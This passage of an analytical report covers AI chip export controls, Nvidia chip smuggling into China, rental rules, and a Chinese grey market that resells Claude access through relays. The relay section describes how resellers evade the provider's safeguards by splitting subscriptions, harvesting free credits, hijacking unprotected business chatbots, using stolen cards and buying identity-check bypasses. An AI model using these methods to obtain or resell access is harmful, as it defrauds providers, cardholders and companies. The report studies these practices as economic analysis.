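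Traders' statements do not settle whether they gain from higher prices. One told the New York Post that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month. It is unclear whether he meant sales or profit, and selling five servers at $3 million each would bring in that much. The Insider's *WP* relays the account of another trader, whom the Washington Post calls Wu. He said that prices rise when the American authorities or Nvidia limit supply, but that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad for business.

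### Nvidia and the US government

Nvidia gets only its ordinary price for a chip that is later smuggled, while others collect the mark-up. It also loses direct sales. When the US government restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter, according to NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*.

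The ban is therefore a loss for Nvidia, but the size of the loss is hard to estimate because, when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it would have sold in China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue rose 103% to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were $2.4 billion, or about 2% of revenue. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It may recover some of the business with weaker chips that need no special permission. Reuters reported in October that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion.

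The US government collects its 25% share of H200 sales as a tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A 25% tariff on the full $2.4 billion in sales would have raised $600 million, but the true figure is probably lower because those sales were not all H200s. There had been little to tax before then. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

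Even on the chips that get through, the tariff captures only a small part of what scarcity adds to the price. At the planned price of $27,000 per H200, the tariff is $6,750. The university's price in October was equivalent to about $65,000, or about $38,000 more than Nvidia had planned to charge.

### Chinese chip makers

The American government protects Chinese chip makers from Nvidia by banning its best chips, and the Chinese government does so by limiting imports of the others. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, has gained most clearly. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 104% to 3.53 billion yuan and its net profit rose 148% to 1.40 billion, according to Yesky's *寒武纪披露2026三季报* (2026). Its net margin, which is net profit as a share of revenue, therefore rose from about 33% to 40% in a year.

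The published accounts show this higher margin, but not how much of it is due to the ban. Demand for AI chips was booming everywhere, and Nvidia doubled its revenue too. Cambricon also sold far less than analysts had forecast, about 6.26 billion yuan, because it was short of manufacturing capacity and memory chips, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期 中国晶片制造商寒武纪产能受限拖累增长* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. American controls on Nvidia protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, but controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how much those companies can produce.

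Margins have not risen at every Chinese company. Hygon, which makes general processors as well as AI chips, saw third-quarter revenue rise 45% but profit only 38%, according to City News Service's *Hygon Posts 38% Surge in Q3 Profit on Domestic Chip Demand*. Its net margin fell from about 19% to 18% as research spending grew faster than sales.

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, and in May it expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, has claimed its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Higher sales and a 20% price increase suggest a higher margin, but Huawei's manufacturer gets fewer usable chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese rival does, which raises costs. No published figure shows what Huawei earns on each chip.

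### Owners who rent out their chips

Anyone in China who already held Nvidia chips gained without smuggling more. When smuggled chips were plentiful, renting one cost less in China than in the United States. By mid-2026 a Financial Times survey found that renting one in China cost at least as much.

In April the rent for a B300 server reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rent, an owner who had paid 4 million yuan for the server in late 2025 could recover the price in 21 months, before counting electricity, staff and idle time. Someone who bought at April's price would need 37 months. The owners' accounts are not public, so the higher margin for early buyers is an inference from these prices, but it requires fewer assumptions than the inference about smugglers' margins.

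At April's rent, a buyer who paid 22 million yuan for a server would need almost ten years to recover the price, which is probably longer than the chip's useful life. Either rents have risen several times since April, or few people buy at that price to rent the server out. A company that needs its own machines to train a model might still pay it.

Chip owners outside China can lose from the same restrictions. After the November rule, Chinese customers cancelled or postponed overseas contracts, and multi-year rents for some advanced chips reportedly fell by 30 to 40% within weeks, mostly in South-East Asia.

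### Do high prices mean that the controls are failing?

Critics argue that the controls enrich middlemen. Freedom Bunker describes a cycle in which each crackdown cuts supply and raises the price, which increases the reward for the next smuggler. A successful delivery does earn more, but the risk also rises, so the average profit may not increase.

Whether middlemen as a group take in more money depends on how much buyers cut back as prices rise. The price of a B300 server rose 5.5-fold between late 2025 and December 2026. If demand had otherwise stayed the same, buyers with a price elasticity of −0.5 would have bought 57% fewer servers and spent more than twice as much in total. At −1.5, they would have bought 92% fewer and spent 57% less. Wu's worry about losing customers suggests that demand becomes more elastic at very high prices, though this is only one trader's view.

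Defenders reply that a high mark-up shows the control is having an effect. Semafor took the spring price rise as a sign that American restrictions were hurting China's technology industry. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The later increase supports this reply, because a mark-up of 14% would have suggested that the control was not keeping many chips out.

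The two arguments are compatible, because a control can make chips scarce and smugglers rich at the same time. A high price doesn't prove that few chips are arriving, since demand may be growing faster than supply. The Chinese government is responsible for part of the H200's mark-up, so the US government cannot count all of it as a success. The US could collect more of the money by licensing more chips and taxing them, but that would give China more computing power, and it would work only if China let the chips in.

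## How do chips and computing power still reach restricted buyers?

Chinese companies obtain American computing power in four ways: they buy advanced chips under licence, buy weaker chips that fall below the legal limits, rent time on chips in other countries, or buy smuggled chips. Smuggling, which here means sending chips to China without the licence that US law requires, has been illegal throughout. The law on the other three has kept changing, and lawyers still disagree about whether some rental deals are legal.

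### Licensed sales

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while the other three got all the chips they requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

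Far fewer chips were delivered than were approved. Shipments had barely begun by July. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, enough to buy about 89,000 H200s at its planned price of $27,000 each, or a tenth of the number approved. China's import limits kept some of Nvidia's chips outside the mainland. AMD's deliveries are unknown.

If all 879,000 approved H200s had arrived, licensing would have supplied more computing power than the central estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This comparison treats an H200 as equal to an H100 because the two do about the same number of operations per second (the H200's advantage is in memory).

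### Weaker chips

For several years, most American AI chips in China were legal because Nvidia had designed them to stay under the export limits. Sellers legally delivered about a million Nvidia chips to China in 2024, mostly these weakened versions, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

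Weakened chips supply much less computing power than the same number of H100s. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Buyers therefore paid around $82,000 per H100-equivalent, three times what Nvidia later planned to charge for an H200. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at running finished models than its processing score suggests. Still, the restriction may leave law-abiding buyers with less computing power for their money, even if the chip has no mark-up.

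### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Researchers can study only the cases that come to light. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data (C4ADS, 2026). It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Some purchases appear in public records because Chinese law doesn't forbid them. C4ADS says its totals are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that a document explicitly names.

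Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that smugglers had brought a total of about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

The estimate combines two calculations. For the first, Epoch AI collected public allegations of chip smuggling from 2024 and 2025, which covered 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived. For example, it counted between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seemed to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. It then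 scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

A simplified version of the calculation makes it clear why the range is so wide:

- Taking the midpoint for Supermicro and Megaspeed leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents.
- If 80% of the reporting is accurate, as Epoch AI assumes, about 150,000 remain.
- If investigators and journalists have discovered a quarter of the trade, the true total is four times as large, or about 600,000.
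- If they have discovered 80% of it, the total is about 190,000, and if only 10%, about 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide almost entirely because of uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI based its central figure of about 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. The article gives the highest plausible rate as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. Using 60% would raise the bottom of the simplified range to about 250,000.

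The second calculation starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI estimated the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) and multiplied it by the estimated number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two calculations, which produced a narrower range than either gives alone. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two calculations are independent, and they are not entirely independent because some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence.

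The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). It modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and through cloud companies that serve as fronts and order in bulk. As a check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

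Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips reached restricted buyers in 2024, which is close to the CNAS figure. But this is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers and their volumes largely from CNAS.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

Chip counts can't be added to figures in H100-equivalents without converting them first. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An H20 then counts as roughly 0.15, an A100 as 0.3 and a B200 as 2.5. Ten thousand chips could therefore be about 1,500 H100-equivalents if they are H20s, or 25,000 if they are B200s.

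The trend also depends on the unit. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell family. The iron law of prohibition would predict this shift to more powerful goods, but lawful buyers elsewhere were also moving to Blackwell chips.

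| Source | What the figure measures | Period | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | Shipments found in trade records | 2023–25 | 50 shipments, about $13.4m |
| CNAS | Estimated smuggling | 2024 | About 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | Public allegations | 2024–25 | 282,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Estimated smuggling | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Reuters | Licences approved | December 2025 – May 2026 | 879,000 chips |

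### The main smuggling cases

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a South-East Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China. The indictment gives a firm figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states that the company is not a defendant.

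The indictment doesn't name the South-East Asian buyer. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI programme, and that Alibaba was among the final customers (*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). The US authorities had not publicly accused either company when Quartz (2026) covered the story. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers.

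In Texas, an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper uncovered an alleged ring that handled $160 million worth of chip shipments, according to GZERO Media. Epoch AI infers from a plea deal by Hao Global, one of the companies involved, that 1,776 H100s reached China. At about $35,000 each, those chips would have cost some $62 million, well below the $160 million reported for the alleged ring.

On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small Californian firm, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, but sent them on to China, where the buyers included the government. At the time, American companies needed no licence to send such servers to Malaysia or Singapore. One order was for 27 H100 servers for about $7.6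 million in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Each server holds eight chips, so the price was about $35,000 a chip.

GZERO Media also describes an August case in which Taiwanese prosecutors accused several people of smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* mentions nine people indicted in Taiwan in September over B300 exports. These may be the same case, since the 74 servers were worth about $540,000 each, close to the ordinary price of a B300 server this year.

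The US government had been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company and former Nvidia partner, since 2024, but the company had not been charged with anything by late November 2026. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips comes from this gap, which is suspicious but doesn't establish where the chips went. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its trade blacklist, including an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent to the group. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with US export controls, and Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing "erroneous".

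Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If that is representative, a few large buyers supply most of the trade, even though dozens of sellers compete inside China. Those large buyers could then keep earning profits that competition would deny to small ones. But large schemes are more likely to attract investigators and reporters, so the list probably under-represents small shipments.

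### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data centre. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That figure covers data-centre capacity in general, so it can't be converted into a number of AI chips. There seems to be no reliable total for rented computing power, and the smuggling estimates don't include it.

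In April 2026 Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted, subject to limits on certain customers and uses. In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on rented compute and stated that an existing control already required a licence where a Chinese company bought the capacity or was its main remote user, meaning that it used more than half. Some rentals that both parties considered lawful may therefore have been violations, though Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deals "significant but contestable".

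### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule controls renting by controlling the supply of chips. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out the main provisions, which would apply as follows:

1. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is about 760. The 1,000 H100s in the example score about 15.8 million and exceed the limit.
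2. Linked sites count together. If half of the chips were in Indonesia and the two data centres shared work over a network, the total would still be 1,000.
3. The rule looks through the customer to its ultimate parent. The subsidiary is in Singapore, but its parent's headquarters are in Beijing, so it counts as Chinese. The rule also covers an intermediary that trains models for the Beijing company or provides models to it.
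4. A supplier that knows about the rental needs a licence to send the data centre any more of the covered chips. If the data centre won't identify its customers, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.
5. If the rental began before the rule was published, the data centre has 90 days to obtain a licence, which means until 17 February 2027. Without one, it may "face future export restrictions", in the words of the rule quoted by Morrison Foerster.

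A customer reaches the threshold with fewer chips if the chips are newer. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a B300 is about 3.5 times as powerful as an H200, in which case about 215 B300s, or 27 servers, would be enough to reach it. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule applies to rentals far below that scale. Rentals below the threshold don't need the new licence, and the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

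A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion high in these countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, though exporters must report shipments to them every month. In the Earthmade case, servers could be shipped from California to Malaysia without a licence, and the alleged offence was the onward shipment. Under the new rule, shipping them to a Malaysian buyer would also require a licence.

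The Bureau will review applications under both provisions case by case, but it still presumes it will deny applications to sell the most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies. So a company that cannot buy a B300 might in principle get permission to rent one, and the chip would stay where the supplier can cut off access.

### What happens when one channel closes

The four channels are substitutes, so closing one should increase demand for the rest. Smuggled chips should be worth more when buyers lose a lawful alternative and less when they regain it. Some evidence supports both predictions, although each rule change coincided with other changes in the market.

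The October 2023 rule barred the weakened chips that Nvidia had been selling in China. In *Written Testimony*, the analyst Gregory Allen finds no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before that month, but industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. This timing is consistent with buyers turning to smuggled chips once the legal ones were barred. However, worldwide demand for the H100 was also growing very quickly, and smuggling might have increased without the new rule.

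The H20 provides a better test, because the US government blocked it in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in H20 sales in the quarter to July, equivalent to about 98,000 H100s at Epoch AI's conversion rate. The Financial Times traced more than $1 billion worth of chips smuggled over roughly the same three months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100s. The smuggled chips were worth an eighth as much as the lost H20 sales but had nearly half as much processing power, because many of them were B200s.

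Not all of those 44,000 were replacements for H20s. Smugglers would have brought in some B200s anyway, since the chip was new and better than anything Chinese companies could buy lawfully. Some servers in the Supermicro case moved within weeks of the restriction, so buyers had probably ordered them beforehand. But the Financial Times can't have found every shipment. When the US government lifted the restriction, demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall, which points to displacement because general growth in AI would not have reduced demand. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not establish whether the grey market recovered.

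The November 2026 rule should push demand back towards chips that are already in China. Chip rents there have risen since then, which makes a smuggled server more valuable, but more servers may not arrive because the rule also makes chips harder to obtain in the countries that smugglers have used most. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of those countries, according to GZERO Media. Nvidia also halted licensed H200 sales at about the same time, which will make the rule's own effect difficult to isolate. Some companies that lose their rented chips may also turn to hosted models, which they can use without controlling any chips.

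## Why is blocked access to AI models resold below the official price?

In the spring of 2026, a banned Nvidia server cost roughly twice as much in China as in the United States. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China either, yet resellers there offered it at 70 to 90% below the official price, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*.

Not every reseller charges less than the official price. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that resell American models. Ten were below the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers did not pick the services at random, so this split can't be generalized to the whole market.

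The simple prohibition model cannot explain the discount, because concealment, seizures and penalties only add to c, the price the seller pays for the goods. If resellers charge a tenth of the official price, they must be paying less than that price themselves, delivering something cheaper than they advertise, or making money from their customers in some other way. Chinese developers joke that resellers profit in three ways at once.

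### Where the discount comes from

Resellers mostly use relays, which are servers outside China that pass a customer's request to the provider under one of the reseller's accounts and return the answer. Customers pay in yuan and need neither a foreign bank card nor a Claude account. Qian puts the usual price at one yuan for use that officially costs $1, or about 15 cents on the dollar. The trade breaks Anthropic's terms. It also breaks Chinese rules on registering AI services, though small operators mostly go unpunished.

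One source of cheap access is the flat-fee subscription. Software developers usually pay Anthropic by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly fee for a large allowance. A Max subscription costs $200 a month, and using its full allowance would cost far more by the token. Flat fees suit the provider because many subscribers use only part of their allowance. A reseller who divides one subscription among several customers uses up the rest. Anthropic then has to supply more chip time, and could make up for it by raising fees or tightening limits for ordinary subscribers. Resellers also exploit discounts for companies and universities. The public gap between subscription and per-token prices makes the practice plausible, but Qian's evidence for it comes from discussions among developers. Nobody has published what share of resold requests go through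 subscriptions.

Free allowances are better documented. Resellers collect the $5 credit Anthropic gives new accounts and buy other customers' unused quotas. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that turn free access to AI products into a service for other software. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could find, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved. The study doesn't measure how much the projects are used, and it is weak evidence about Claude, because only two of the first 76 projects drew on Claude's website. The most common sources include the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, so people evidently repackage free access even without a ban to motivate them.

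Sometimes an unrelated business pays, because resellers get access through its unprotected chatbot. Hou and colleagues mention a project that turned the customer-service chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, into a programming assistant. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that also lists unprotected chatbots as a source of supply.

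Accounts bought with stolen card details cost the reseller almost nothing. The cardholder bears the loss, or the provider does if the bank reverses the payment after the provider has supplied the chip time. Lenhard's main source for this was a Chinese forum thread. Qian thinks it is hard to verify how much of the supply is stolen, and IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that people who alleged the same thing in another forum offered no evidence of how common it is.

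Resellers can also charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one, at the customer's expense. Wu and colleagues found that answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten low-price services and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Altered instructions or settings could also have changed the answers. An earlier audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also found signs of substitution.

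The advertised discount may be misleading because it applies to the price per token, and the reseller counts the tokens. A 90% discount saves the buyer nothing if the reseller counts ten times as many tokens as the official provider would. Five of the 20 services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than Anthropic or OpenAI did for the same request.

The last possible source of income is customers' data. A relay can record every request and answer, and the records would be useful for distillation. Selling them would compromise the privacy of customers and of employers whose code appears in the requests. Several Chinese developers have claimed that relays use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. Qian says the systematic sale of records is unverified. Collections of Claude's answers circulate online, but their origin is unclear.

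Later coverage has been less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* states as fact that reselling records helps keep prices low. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, does the same, though it later warns that Qian's report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Neither article adds new evidence.

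### How a tenth of the price can cover costs

As an invented example, suppose a reseller supplies requests that would cost $10,000 a month at the official price. Three $200 subscriptions cover $6,000 of that, assuming each yields $2,000 worth of use, and free allowances cover the other $4,000. Servers, payment fees and replacements for closed accounts cost another $300.

| Where the supply comes from | Cost of supply | Other costs | Break-even price, as a share of the official price |
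|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, and the rest free | $600 | $300 | 9% |
| Subscriptions, and the rest at the official price | $4,600 | $300 | 49% |
| Everything at the official price | $10,000 | $300 | 103% |

The reseller in the top row charges a tenth of the official price, takes in $1,000 and keeps $100, without faking a model or selling records. Qian argues that resellers charging 10% or even 5% of the official price need income from records. In this example, a reseller would need that income at 5% but not at 10%, though the threshold depends entirely on how much of the supply is free. The reseller in the bottom row pays for every unit and charges more than the official price, as the prohibition model predicts.

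Resellers' low costs allow them to charge less than the official price, and competition seems to make them do so. Chinese customers cannot lawfully buy from Anthropic, so a reseller without competitors could charge more than the official price and keep the difference. But a reselling business is cheap to start, partly because free software written for legitimate use handles much of the operation. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 run on it.

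But cheap supply is limited, and a reseller who runs out must pay the official price for further requests. If resale prices stay at a tenth of the official price, either the cheap supply has kept up with demand or resellers are answering some requests with cheaper models. The test results for low-price services make the second explanation plausible for at least some resellers.

### Did each new restriction create its own market?

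Anthropic has long required a foreign phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. It has added further restrictions since 2025:

- **5 September 2025:** it bars any organisation that companies based in unsupported regions, such as China, own by more than half, wherever that organisation operates.
- **April 2026:** it begins asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.
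- **August and September 2026:** it steps up its search for users in unsupported countries and for people who resell access, according to Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026).
- **12 November 2026:** an updated policy makes eligibility depend on both location and ownership, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes.

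Qian argues that every layer of control has produced a matching layer of evasion. Tom's Hardware goes further and concludes that the controls created these markets "rather than reducing overall unauthorized access". Supporting that conclusion would require measuring unauthorised use before and after a restriction.

The available figures mostly count sellers, so they show that a trade exists but not its volume. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* cites a November 2026 count of 28 listings from 16 online sellers who offered help with Claude's identity checks. An occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information, for *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, that six of the building's about 30 tenants sell access to American models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*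 (2026) repeats this figure without mentioning that it comes from one occupant, and adds that tens of thousands of such businesses reportedly exist in China.

Vedomosti comes closer to measuring the scale of unauthorised use. It calculated from Anthropic's share prospectus that customers whom the company later classed as violators had paid it $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion between January and September 2026, or 5 to 7% of its revenue. The estimate is worldwide and excludes people who used free or stolen access. It also covers only one period, so it cannot show whether unauthorised use rose or fell. The newspaper estimates that the Russian grey market running through Chinese relays is worth 100 to 150 million roubles a month, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison there either.

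The trade in identities predates the identity checks of April 2026, which brought it new customers. Cheng traces it back to at least 2019, when an investor in Beijing paid 600 yuan for another person's documents to qualify for a cryptocurrency sale. A broker who now arranges Claude checks told Cheng that the people overseas who do the work are mostly the same ones who did it for cryptocurrency exchanges.

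### What the checks can still do

An identity check can be worthwhile even if determined users get past it, because it raises their costs. One online shop that Cheng found charges $20 to get an account through Claude's identity check. That adds 10% to the cost of a $200 subscription, but it is four times the value of a $5 free credit. The reseller in the example would need 800 new accounts to collect $4,000 in such credits, and getting them all through the check would cost $16,000. Universal checks should therefore push resellers away from free accounts and towards fewer, larger ones. Anthropic checks only some users, so the effect is probably much smaller. IANS reports that resellers have begun to sign business contracts through foreign shell companies, which fits the prediction.

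Closing accounts sooner affects the price less. If each subscription in the example yields only half its allowance before Anthropic closes it, the reseller needs six subscriptions instead of three, and the break-even price rises by two-thirds, from 9% to 15% of the official price. The reseller can still offer customers 85% off without losing money.

Evidence from Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude either, suggests that checks remove many people who hold their own accounts. A technical manager at MWS AI, a Russian company, told the news agency TASS that about nine in ten active Russian accounts had met some restriction, from a request for identification to a complete block. He said that fewer than 5% of users asked for identification had passed. A blogger's survey, reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia, found smaller losses. In it, 50 of the 76 respondents who showed Russian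 documents lost access, as did 16 of the 33 who showed foreign ones. Neither source is representative. Checks can also catch the wrong people. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes a Russian living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, who lost his account straight after showing his passport. The reason for the block is unclear.

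Some people who lose their accounts probably move to relays. A relay's customers don't need their own accounts and never face an identity check, and the reseller can spread the cost of one verified account over many customers. Identity checks are therefore a much bigger obstacle to opening a personal account than to buying from a relay. Anthropic appears to recognise the problem. Its spokesman Michael Aciman says in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that the company also works to detect and disrupt relay networks.

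Even determined users respond to the cost of replacing lost accounts. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company in China, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts and kept buying replacements because the model solved problems that would stump a well-paid programmer. He has since added three accounts for Google's Gemini, and may switch his spending to Gemini if he loses another Claude account. The restriction would then have worked for Anthropic. But a government that wanted to keep American models out of China would have gained nothing, because he would still be using an American model that isn't offered in mainland China.

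### When a ban raises the price

The relay trade is more like selling stolen bicycles than bootlegging whisky. A thief can sell a bicycle for less than the shop does because he didn't pay for it. If the police make stealing riskier, the thief's price goes up, but it can stay well below the shop's. In the prohibition model, the cost c is close to zero for whatever the reseller gets free, so losing some of it costs the reseller almost nothing. The provider, a cardholder or another company pays for the chip time.

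Comparing the resale price with the official price therefore doesn't show the effect of Anthropic's restrictions. They may have made resold access more expensive than it would otherwise be, even though it costs far less than the official service. To find out, researchers would need to compare the resale price with what similar resellers charge where Anthropic sells freely, and nobody seems to have done this.

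Sellers of whole accounts have fewer ways to get their supply free, and their prices look closer to what the prohibition model predicts. The shop in Cheng's report asked $180 a month for Claude Max in November 2026. With the $20 identity check, the first month costs $200, the same as the official subscription that Qian describes. The shop asked $80 a month for the smaller Pro subscription, four times the $20 that Anthropic charged when it launched the plan in the United States. One shop's asking prices are weak evidence, but they fit a narrower version of the theory, in which a ban pushes the price above the usual one only where the seller must pay for each unit. Smugglers nearly always have to pay for their chips, whereas relays can often get someone else to pay for the tokens.

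## What risks fall on the users of restricted models and chips?

Like people who buy banned drugs, buyers of smuggled chips and resold model access have little protection against dishonest sellers. Restrictions on AI have also harmed customers who broke no rules. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two strongest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, including Americans.

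### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

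- **9 June:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **12 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sends Anthropic a letter that requires a licence before any foreign national may use either model, inside or outside the United States. This covers Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disables both models for all users within hours.
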